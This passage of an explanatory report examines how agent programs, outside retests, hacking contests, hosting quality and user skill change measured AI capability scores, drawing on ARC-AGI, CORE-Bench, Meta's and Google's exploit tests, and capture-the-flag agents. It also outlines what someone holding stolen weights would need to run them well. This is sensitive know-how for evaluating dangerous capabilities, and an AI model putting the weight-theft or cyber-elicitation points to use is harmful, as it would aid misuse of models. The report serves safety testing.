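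The programs also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning programs had a text editor and a search tool, usually the model company's own. On Opus 4.7, both planning programs improved on ReAct by similar amounts, so the search tool may explain as much of the difference as the planning does. Planning can matter by itself, though. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% with the planner and executor, clearly less than with the planner, actor and rater, which had the same tools. Starace worked alone, completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. With reasoning on, models might plan well enough without help from the program.

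CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, showed an even larger difference. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had built a standard program, CORE-Agent, to compare models fairly. In December 2025, the team's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent and 78% in Claude Code, a 36-point difference due to the program. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had found the improvement, and the team confirmed it. The Claude Code score later rose to 95%, but only because the team corrected the grading of eight tasks and removed one impossible task.

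Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4 also scored higher in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, rising from 44% to 62% and from 33% to 47%. But Opus 4.1 scored 51% in CORE-Agent, almost 10 points more than in Claude Code. The team isn't sure why. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones.

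METR's results make the second explanation, that CORE-Agent was a poor fit for Opus 4.5, more plausible. METR tested the same model and found no advantage for Claude Code over a plain loop. If training for Claude Code had been worth 36 points, some of that benefit should have appeared in METR's tests. However, the two tests use different tasks, so this is not a clean comparison.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

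ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, published two sets of scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The highest score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The table gives the scores and costs for each reasoning setting, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

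| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

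The two best scores come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points with both at maximum effort and 80 points with both at low effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

The two programs differ in what information the model retains. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, which lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter lets a model use its developer's memory features. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning between requests, in a form the tester can't read, and compact the conversation when it gets long.

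OpenAI had already examined this with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features, so the official program ran the model under unfamiliar conditions.

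Retained reasoning may not explain all of Astra's gain. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little private reasoning to keep, but its score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. So how the program handles the rest of the conversation probably matters too. ARC Prize doesn't report what each feature contributes.

Outsiders can use the same features. OpenAI offers both through its Responses API, which it recommends to programmers, and says they can keep the reasoning simply by referring to the previous reply. At launch, OpenAI announced that Astra would also become available through its API. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are open to all API users and weren't developed for the test, but rules out programs made specially for it. ARC Prize also publishes its testing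 software, so outsiders can run the public games.

The 37-point difference therefore measures how much a customer loses by using an interface without these features, not OpenAI's lead over its customers. ARC Prize chose such an interface to treat all companies alike, but a customer who didn't know about the features could lose as much.

Someone who stole Astra's weights would not get OpenAI's memory software. But anyone running the model can see everything it writes, including its reasoning, and can leave that text in the conversation. They could also imitate compaction by asking the model for a summary. The model might perform worse if these summaries differed from the kind it saw in training, but no outsider has had the weights to test this.

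Strong models can also build some of the software themselves. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third program, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols. For some tasks, an agent program may therefore need to provide little more than a place to run code.

### Why the studies disagree

Some tasks depend on the agent program more than others. To repair a software fault, a model mostly has to read files, edit them and run tests, all of which it can do from a command line. In Liu and Han's study, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line, or reverting to a version from a year earlier each changed Claude Opus 5's result by at most one task out of 45. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to remember what it learned many moves ago, so the program needs to keep that information.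 GAIA requires good access to the web.

Spending limits can also create differences. By the formula above, with 500 tokens added per step and no compaction, a budget of 8 million input tokens allows about 177 steps in mini-SWE-agent but only 149 in Claude Code. A 100-step task fits the budget in either program, but a 160-step task would fail in Claude Code. A larger budget removes this kind of gap, so a wealthy actor can tolerate an inefficient program, but it wouldn't help with a program that discards information. Astra's Standard runs, for example, cost more than its Provider Adapter runs and still scored far lower.

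An agent program can score poorly just because it is badly connected to the test. Liu and Han cite a study in which one program scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the test and 73.4% with a full one. METR at first marked some correct answers from Claude Code and Codex as wrong because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. Internet access can inflate scores. When Liu and Han allowed it in early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network.

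Finally, a model may do worse in a program that wasn't used in its training. Thangarajah and colleagues ran open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified in four programs. Most of the public training data for such models comes from one of these programs, OpenHands. The table compares two fine-tuned models with the models they started from.

| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
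|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (starting model) | 29.0 | 8.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6 | 37.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (starting model) | 25.2 | 14.0 | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7 | 20.4 | 46.0 | 35.8 |

The Nebius model lost 29 points between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while its starting model lost only 11. The SWE-Lego model scored 8.4% in OpenCode because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, which a small piece of translation software might fix. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models depend on the program they trained in. But the starting models' scores also varied by program. Between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B fell from 29% to 8%, a larger proportional drop than in either fine-tuned model. Both fine-tuned models also beat their starting models in every program, except for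 the SWE-Lego model in OpenCode.

Larger commercial models seem to depend less on a familiar program, at least on coding tasks. Opus 5.5 did nearly as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own program than in the other three. The leaderboard team behind CORE-Bench still expects developers to gain a systematic advantage, because they can train a model to suit their own program and other companies can't. Customers share this advantage when the developer sells the program, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, but a company building its own agent program around someone else's model would be at a disadvantage.

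Holders of the weights can retrain the model to suit whatever program they prefer, and they may not need much data. Thangarajah and colleagues fine-tuned a model on successful solutions to only 576 tasks, all collected in Claude Code and each with a written plan. The model's scores also rose in programs that weren't used in training.

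## Contests and retests that raised earlier scores

In the comparisons above, one team usually ran all the agent programs. In other cases, one team published a score for a model and a second team later got a much higher score from it. Two older examples come from computer security, where low early scores had suggested that models could do little harm.

### Two security tests

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) reported Meta's tests of how well language models could exploit flaws in short programs. Most models scored zero on tasks involving buffer overflows, a kind of memory error, and GPT-4 Turbo got 5% of the available marks. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

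Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, ran GPT-4 Turbo on the same tasks in their own agent program, Naptime, which let the model reason in writing, use tools and work in up to 16 steps. Meta had asked for an answer with no reasoning. The two researchers first repeated Meta's test and got similarly low scores, so a change in the model can't explain the higher scores with Naptime. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores as percentages of full marks. The second task type, called advanced memory corruption, covers a wider range of memory errors.

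| Task type and method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), Meta's prompt | 26 | 32 | 32 |
| Memory corruption (corrected), Naptime | 32 | 51 | 55 |

On buffer overflows, nearly all the gain came from the method. Twenty attempts with Meta's prompt produced only partial solutions, worth half marks, so the score would probably have levelled off around 50% even with more attempts.

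The improvement on memory corruption was smaller than the headline result suggests. Glazunov and Brand reported 76% for GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 16% in Meta's paper. But some tasks had an easy solution that Meta hadn't intended, and the model's score fell to 55% once the Google team removed it. Detecting success more reliably also raised the score with Meta's prompt, from 12% to 26% on the corrected tasks. With 20 attempts for each method, Naptime's advantage was 23 points.

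Naptime hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, which scored 21% on buffer overflows with 20 attempts in Naptime and 19% with Meta's prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% in Naptime, but up to 72% after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence that stated the goal of the task. They had left this sentence out at first, although their team had worked on Naptime for about a year. They agreed with part of Meta's conclusion, since they thought models still needed substantial progress before they could help much in the daily work of security researchers.

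The other test, InterCode-CTF, has 100 capture-the-flag challenges from a practice site for high-school students. Each is a security puzzle in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. The test's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Google DeepMind later reported 24 out of 81 for its own Gemini 1.0, and another group reached 72 out of 100 with an elaborate agent program. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, then reported 81 out of 85, or 95%.

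These teams used different models and left out different tasks. Palisade excluded 15 tasks it considered unsolvable in its set-up, mostly because they needed web pages that no longer existed. If all 15 counted as failures, its score would be 81%, still well above 72%.

Palisade's own runs with GPT-4o give a cleaner comparison. In the original agent program, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. In Palisade's program, it solved 79 with five attempts. The score of 81 came from having a stronger model, o1-preview, write the plans. No single improvement explains the rise, since the total never fell below 73 when Turtayev and colleagues undid changes to the program one at a time.

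The model may have seen some of the answers in training. When the researchers asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Nine lucky or remembered answers wouldn't explain a rise from 43 to 79, but they make the 95% less impressive. The whole improvement took five weeks, according to *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025).

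### Small teams on ARC-AGI-2

Each task in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the puzzle games described earlier, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. ARC Prize verifies scores on 120 tasks that it keeps from the public.

Two small outside teams led the verified results in late 2025 and early 2026. One was Poetiq, a six-person startup that hadn't trained a model of its own, according to Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google’s Gemini 3*. The other was Johan Land, an independent researcher. The figures below for Gemini 3 Pro alone come from ARC Prize (2025), and the rest come from Land (2026), *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*.

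| System | Builder | Score (%) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 31 | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 37.6 | $2.40 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | Google | 45.1 | $77.16 |
| GPT-5.2, extra-high effort | OpenAI | 52.9 | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's program | Poetiq | 54.0 | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, high effort | OpenAI | 54.2 | $15.72 |
| Combination of three models | Land | 72.9 | $38.99 |

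Poetiq's program repeatedly improves a draft answer using feedback. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at about 38 times the cost. It scored 9 points more than Deep Think, Google's own version of the model for long reasoning, at less than half the cost. The test had 120 tasks, so the 23-point gain is very probably not due to chance, though the 9-point difference could be.

Land's system used GPT-5.2, a preview version of Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. It produced up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini and one from Claude. Some candidates came from reading the grids as text, some from viewing them as a picture and some from writing a program. If the first eight largely agreed, the system stopped there. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read the reasoning behind all the candidates and each picked two answers, and the system submitted the two answers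 with the most support as its guesses.

The result was 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 alone at about 20 times the cost. For the same money, a user could have run GPT-5.2 about 20 times, but would then have had to choose two answers without an automatic checker. Land analyzed a separate run on 120 public tasks, which contain 167 test grids. At least one candidate answer was right on 144 grids, and the system got 128 right. Taking the two most common answers would have got 120. In one puzzle, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judges picked the only correct one. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from generating many varied answers, and a smaller part from judging them well.

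Several of Land's findings were hard to guess in advance. Detailed instructions on how to reason made the system worse at the hardest puzzles, as did splitting the work into stages. Slightly distorted pictures of the grids worked better than exact ones. A poor choice of text format for the grids reduced performance by around 10%. People learn such things by trying them, as the laser builders did with electrodes. But Land published the code, the failed ideas and the full records of the public run, so the next team can start from them.

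Land combined three companies' models, so the 72.9% isn't a score for any single model. Poetiq's result is weaker evidence that one model could have done nearly as well. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq claimed 75% with GPT-5.2 alone, though not on ARC Prize's official hidden tasks. Land's system scored 76.1% on the public tasks.

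These cases show that outsiders can get a higher score from a model than its developer's own product does. A safety tester who relied on the products' scores would have underestimated the models by about 20 points on these puzzles. The cases don't show that Land or Poetiq is better at elicitation than OpenAI or Google, because the companies' scores come from general products. Either company might have matched the outsiders if it had built a program specifically for these puzzles. An observer quoted by The Decoder also doubted that Poetiq's approach would work on other tasks.

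Land also had his system ready almost as soon as the models came out. He spent several months developing the method on earlier models, built the final system with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 in December 2025, and submitted it on 15 December. An outsider can make the delay L very short by preparing a method before a model comes out. The lead may not last long either, because Land reports that newer models had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and ARC Prize expects AI companies to build such refinement methods into their own services.

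### Palisade's two contests

In March 2025, Palisade tried crowdsourced elicitation, its term for asking many teams at once to draw out AI capabilities. It invited builders of AI agents to compete against people in two capture-the-flag contests run with the company Hack The Box. The first, *AI vs. Humans*, had 20 challenges, 403 registered teams and a $7,500 prize pool. Entrants could solve the challenges on their own computers, without connecting to other machines. Teams with equal scores were ranked by speed.

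| AI agent | Challenges solved (of 20) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 66 |

Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that React&Plan, its agent from the InterCode work, would solve about half the challenges. React&Plan solved 14, and four other agents solved 19 each. The time spent building an agent made little visible difference among the top scorers. CAI's makers spent about 500 hours on their program, and the person behind imperturbable spent 17. Palisade's second agent was Claude Code with instructions for such contests. FCT, which also solved 19, came from one of the leading AI developers.

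So many agents finished one challenge short of the maximum that the contest couldn't distinguish the best from the good. *CAI* (2025), a paper about the winning agent, interprets the close scores as a hint that AI teams are more consistent than human teams, but the scores would also be close if the test was too easy for most of the AI teams.

The second contest, *Cyber Apocalypse*, had 8,129 registered human teams and 62 challenges, which were more varied than the first contest's. Only two of the AI teams took part, with four agents.

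| AI agent | Challenges solved (of 62) | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 |
| Palisade's Aider | 3 | 2,953 |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 |

CAI finished just outside the top tenth of all registered teams and solved four times as many challenges as the agent that had tied with it a week earlier. About two-thirds of the challenges required a connection to another machine. Palisade hadn't designed its agents for that, which probably explains much of the gap.

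Petrov and Volkov describe several of the agent programs but mostly don't name the models inside them. Palisade's best agent and part of imperturbable's used Claude Code, which probably means they used Anthropic's models. React&Plan had used GPT-4o and o1-preview in 2024 but may have used other models in the contests. The contests therefore compare whole systems, and some of the differences may come from the models rather than from how well people used them.

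The evidence for crowdsourcing is also mixed. In the first contest, Claude Code solved as many challenges as any outsider's agent, so Palisade could have learned nearly as much by trying Claude Code in-house. In the second, an outside team found four times as much as Palisade's own agents did.

### How much of the best score is luck

When many teams try, the best score will be well above the average even if all the teams are equally good. Suppose n equally skilled teams have scores that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best is expected to exceed the mean by σEₙ, where

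$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected lead grows as follows.

| Number of teams | Eₙ | Expected lead of the best over the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 points |

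If 100 such teams average 50%, the winner will score about 62.5% by chance alone. On a fresh set of similar tasks, that team's expected score would be 50%.

Usually the spread comes from both skill and luck. If skill has standard deviation σₛ and luck has σₗ, a team that scored x when the mean was m can expect a retest score of

$$m + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_l^2}\,(x - m)$$

If the standard deviation were 4 points for skill and 3 for luck, the total would still be 5, but 64% of a lead would remain on a retest, so the winner's 12.5-point lead would shrink to 8.

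Luck can't explain the largest gains reported here. A repeat of Meta's buffer overflow test gave 2%, while the same model scored 71% in Naptime with one attempt. Land adjusted his system on the public tasks, where it scored 76.1%, and it scored only about 3 points lower on hidden ones. Those adjustments may not account for the whole drop, because the official test's privacy setting prevented the model from running its code, and many requests to OpenAI failed. But Land ran each test only once, so the exact score is uncertain by several points.

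Some contests reveal large differences in skill. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to that year's public ARC-AGI-2 competition, which strictly limited computation. The five prizewinners scored 24.0%, 16.5%, 12.6%, 6.7% and 6.5%. If that many teams were equally skilled and differed only by luck, first place should be only about 0.6 standard deviations above fifth. The 17.5-point gap would then require a standard deviation of about 29 points and put the fifth team some 80 points above the average, which is impossible because it scored only 6.5%. The teams chose their own models and training, so the differences aren't purely in elicitation, but a typical team clearly scored far below the best.

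Published retests, like the published comparisons of further training, probably overrepresent successes. They are still good evidence that a low score can be badly wrong, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how often this happens.

Whether the best score or the typical one matters depends on the decision. A company choosing a model cares about the results its own staff will get. Someone assessing the danger of releasing a model's weights has to consider the most capable person who might misuse them, and also what less capable people could do with a published method. Poetiq and Land both released their code, so a programmer who could not have devised either system may still be able to run it if they can pay the model's fees.

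### Paying people to find more

Petrov and Volkov propose elicitation bounties, prizes for whoever gets the highest performance from AI on a given task. They suggest that public agencies pay for AI tracks in some of the hundreds of security contests already held each year. AI companies could use the results to check their own tests. A small test team is a limited substitute for a whole research community, and a bounty addresses this by involving part of that community before the model causes harm.

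The low cost of Palisade's contests may be misleading, because a bounty that had to attract specialists to months of new work would need to pay far more. The winner, CAI, earned $750, or $1.50 for each of the roughly 500 hours its makers had spent on it, so they presumably had other reasons to build it. None of the nine security startups Palisade invited accepted, although CAI's makers, themselves a startup, asked to join.

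The contest's result would also be only another lower bound. Entrants who have only a chat interface can't show what people could do by fine-tuning the weights, and a six-day contest can't show what a year of work would achieve. A sponsor can reduce the effect of luck by running the winning systems again on hidden tasks, as ARC Prize does with its final ranking. If the contest tests dangerous abilities, publishing the winning methods would let attackers use them, but keeping them secret would prevent other entrants from building on them and probably lower the best score.

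## Measurements of the same weights on different hosts

An agent program depends on someone running the model's weights. Many companies do this for open-weight models and sell access. These hosts start from the same published weights, so if their services score differently on the same test, the difference comes from how they run the model.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, in August 2025. Artificial Analysis soon tested it at eleven hosts on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that six hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%, or four questions fewer, and CompactifAI scored 36.7%. Azure had been using an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for running models. That version ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium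 effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed the fault, and Azure reached 93.3% within days. CompactifAI probably scored low because its business is selling highly compressed models that cost less to run.

### How a host can lose accuracy

Compression often means quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values, while a 4-bit number can take only 16. Storing 120 billion weights takes 240 gigabytes at 16 bits each but 60 at 4 bits, so the host needs fewer chips. Rounding the weights can make the model worse, though some developers choose low precision themselves. OpenAI published most of gpt-oss's weights only in a new 4-bit format, so hosts had to adapt software written for other models.

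A host also has to format the model's input correctly. A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, with markers that show where each message starts and who wrote it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony, so the host has to convert customers' messages into it. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrong format can cause one error after another, and at the least makes the model worse at using tools.

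gpt-oss can also call a tool in the middle of its reasoning, and it needs that reasoning back along with the tool's result. The host must therefore return the reasoning to the customer's program, which must send it back. In the most common interface, some software labels this text "reasoning" and other software "reasoning_content". A program that looks for the wrong label will lose it, much as the Standard harness lost GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

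A model writes a tool call as text, and the host's software has to recognise it, extract the tool's name and inputs, and put them into a fixed structure. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's own service for its model Kimi K2. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all with correctly structured inputs. The first attempt with a standard vLLM installation was "broken", even though it used the published weights.

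Hosts also limit how much text the model can read and write. A host has to keep intermediate results in memory for every token of a conversation, so shorter conversations let it serve more customers at once. A reasoning model may reach the limit before it answers. The research organisation Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for the science test GPQA Diamond, but several hosts allowed fewer. Some hosts cut answers off before they reached the advertised limit.

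Finally, a host or customer can choose the wrong settings for picking words. One such setting is the temperature T, which changes the model's probability pᵢ for each possible next token to

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the token probabilities stay as they are. At 0.5, a token with a probability of 60% rises to 78% if the two alternatives have probabilities of 30% and 10%, so the model's answers become less varied. Moonshot found that wrong settings of this kind caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users reported for its reasoning model K2 Thinking. It now enforces a temperature of 1 on its own service when the model reasons.

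### The Endpoint Accuracy Index

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began measuring these losses systematically. It runs the official weights on computers it rents or owns, then compares each host's service (an "endpoint") with this reference on three tests.

| Test | Task | Questions | Repeats | Faults that lower the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-500 | Calling tools correctly | 500 | 3 | Misread tool calls, limits on tools |
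| HLE-250 | Hard expert questions | 250 | 10 | Short output limits, reduced reasoning, low precision |
| AA-LCR-25 | Reasoning over about 100,000 tokens of documents | 25 | 10 | Small context windows, empty replies |

According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, the reference uses the settings that the developer and the makers of the serving software recommend. For the first three models it ran on eight Nvidia B200 chips. The firm publishes the software versions and main settings, so anyone with similar hardware can repeat the set-up. If a host scores b, h and l on the three tests and the reference scores b₀, h₀ and l₀, the index is

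$$I = \frac{100}{3}\left(\frac{b}{b_0} + \frac{h}{h_0} + \frac{l}{l_0}\right)$$

A host that matches the reference on two tests but gets half its score on the third has an index of 83%.

The first results differed by model. With Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored no more than half the reference score on the expert questions. With gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference, a gap that alone would lower the index by about 14 points. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error. Hosts that scored below the reference generally produced fewer tokens, about half as many in the worst cases.

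Version 1.1 of the index followed in November, with more precise long-document results. The table gives later figures from Artificial Analysis' October comparison of GLM-5.2 hosts and its November comparisons of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3 hosts.

| Model | Index version | Hosts measured | Range | Hosts below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0 | 11 | 73–100% | DeepInfra (73%), Scaleway (75%) |
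| gpt-oss-120b | 1.1 | 15 | 78–104% | Google Vertex (78%), Together AI (81%) |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 11 | 95–101% | None |

Scores slightly above 100% probably reflect chance. DeepInfra offered GLM-5.2 in 4-bit form at the lowest price. Nebius also used 4 bits but scored 100%, so low precision alone doesn't explain DeepInfra's result.

Artificial Analysis chose questions that separate good installations from bad ones and gave extra weight to the hard questions. A customer with short, easy requests would probably notice much smaller differences. The margins of error come from repeating the same questions, so they show how reliably a host differs on these tests but are of little use for judging differences on other kinds of work.

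### Testing whether two services run the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) describes a way to check a host without knowing the correct answers, which is useful because few people can write a scored test for every task they care about. An auditor sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the weights, then compares the answers character by character. The auditor might use 25 prompts and collect an average of 10 answers to each.

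Let A be the average share of positions at which two reference answers to the same prompt have the same character, B the same average for two of the host's answers, and C the average for one answer of each kind. The distance between the two services is then

$$D = A + B - 2C$$

If the host runs the original model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, and D is close to zero. If A is 10%, B is 14% and C is 10.5%, for example, D is 0.03. To test whether chance could produce this value, the auditor can mix all the answers, split them at random many times and recalculate D for each split. If fewer than 1% of the splits give a D at least this large, chance is an unlikely explanation.

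In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine hosts, all running Meta's Llama models. Eleven services differed from Meta's published weights. At a 1% error rate, chance alone would produce fewer than one such result. The eleven included all four of Perplexity's services and three of Amazon's four. One Perplexity service had a D of 0.03, about the same as the distance between the Llama model it ran and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed any change that could affect the output.

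A host can change a model's outputs without making them worse, for example by adding a hidden watermark. On a programming benchmark, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation. Passing the test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. In simulations with one Llama model, the test always detected 4-bit rounding but caught 8-bit rounding only 7% of the time. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, disclosed that it used quantization, and all four of its services passed.

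### Why developers check other companies' installations

Moonshot AI says it published the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that anyone can run on a host, because customers who get bad answers from a host may blame the model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, reports a "stark contrast" on one benchmark between Moonshot's own service and other hosts'. Moonshot then tested various hosts and found that the difference was widespread. It had already found significant differences in tool calling with an earlier version of the tests, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

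That earlier tool, which EvalScope's *k2 verifier* adapts, sends a host the same prompts that Moonshot has run on its own service. It checks whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases, and whether the calls have the right structure. It measures agreement on when to call a tool with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{2m + u + v}$$

Here m is the number of prompts on which both services call a tool, u the number on which only Moonshot's does, and v the number on which only the host's does. If m is 850, u is 150 and v is 50, the score is 89%. Even a perfect installation would probably score below 100%, because the model picks its words partly at random.

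The 2026 version has six checks, covering settings, two kinds of image task, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. Long answers can reveal memory faults and rounding errors that short ones don't. Running all six checks took about 15 hours on 16 chips. Moonshot also helps the makers of vLLM and similar programs fix faults, and gives hosts new models before release so they can test their installations.

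OpenAI's guide helps hosts check that they are running gpt-oss correctly. The company published two working implementations of the model and checked the one in vLLM. Hosts can run a quick test of tool calls, which a correct installation should pass with no invalid requests and a success rate above 90%. OpenAI warns that passing doesn't guarantee accuracy, so hosts should also compare their scores in mathematics, science and health with its published ones. OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous attackers could make it, but that requires far more skill than running the model.

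Moonshot competes with the hosts it checks, so it may benefit when they look unreliable. But the independent figures for Kimi K3 show little difference between hosts. Moonshot's own service scored 100%, and every other host scored at least 95%.

### Inability and choice

Azure's old software and the first vLLM installation of Kimi K2 reflect a lack of knowledge or care. A short output limit or heavy compression is more likely to be a choice, which the host could reverse by spending more on each customer. A host that makes such a choice may be able to get the full score, so its result is weak evidence of S(M, a, t), the best that it could do. Its customers still get worse performance unless they switch to another host.

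Moonshot says that users often choose a host for speed and cost and may overlook accuracy, which gives hosts a motive to sacrifice it, though the scores don't show a host's reasons. Cheaper hosts aren't always less accurate. For gpt-oss-120b, CoreWeave had the lowest cost per task, at 7 cents, and an index of 100%, while Google Vertex cost 21 cents and scored 78%. CoreWeave was slow, though, at 11 minutes per task. Cerebras took less than a minute, but it cost 76 cents and scored 92%. Artificial Analysis's *All Releases* shows that the company now leaves hosts below 90% out of at least one of its comparisons of cost and speed, so a host that cuts accuracy may lose some customers.

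### With and without a reference installation

Most of the gap disappears when hosts have a good installation to copy. Of the 37 services in the index results for GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, 29 scored at least 95% of the reference. Nobody has compared the same model with and without published instructions, so part of this success may come from the hosts' experience. Epoch AI found that hosts served established models noticeably better than new ones, because they fix early faults over time. A lack of instructions doesn't explain why some services still fall short more than a year after gpt-oss came out.

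Someone who stole a private model's weights might have no such instructions. They would need the program that turns text into the model's tokens, the model's exact architecture, the conversation and tool-call formats, and the right settings. They would also need known scores to check their results against, or they might mistake a faulty installation for a weak model. A thief who also copied the developer's serving software would have most of this.

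Even without that software, a thief could send the same prompts to their copy and to the developer's public service, if it ran the same weights, and compare the answers. Gao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for less than a dollar per test. Hidden instructions, filters and undisclosed reasoning would make the comparison less exact, and an unreleased model has no public service to compare against. The thief could also fine-tune the model to use a familiar format. Skilled engineers could probably solve these problems in days or weeks for a model with a conventional design, but the public evidence comes only from models whose developers wanted others to run them.

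## Trials of people using the same model

Even on a well-run service, two people using the same chat interface can get very different results from one model, because they ask different questions, supply different facts and judge the answers differently. In the notation introduced earlier, they are different actors with the same M and the same kind of access. Several recent trials measured how much of a model's ability people get when they use it.

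### Security challenges with and without a person in between

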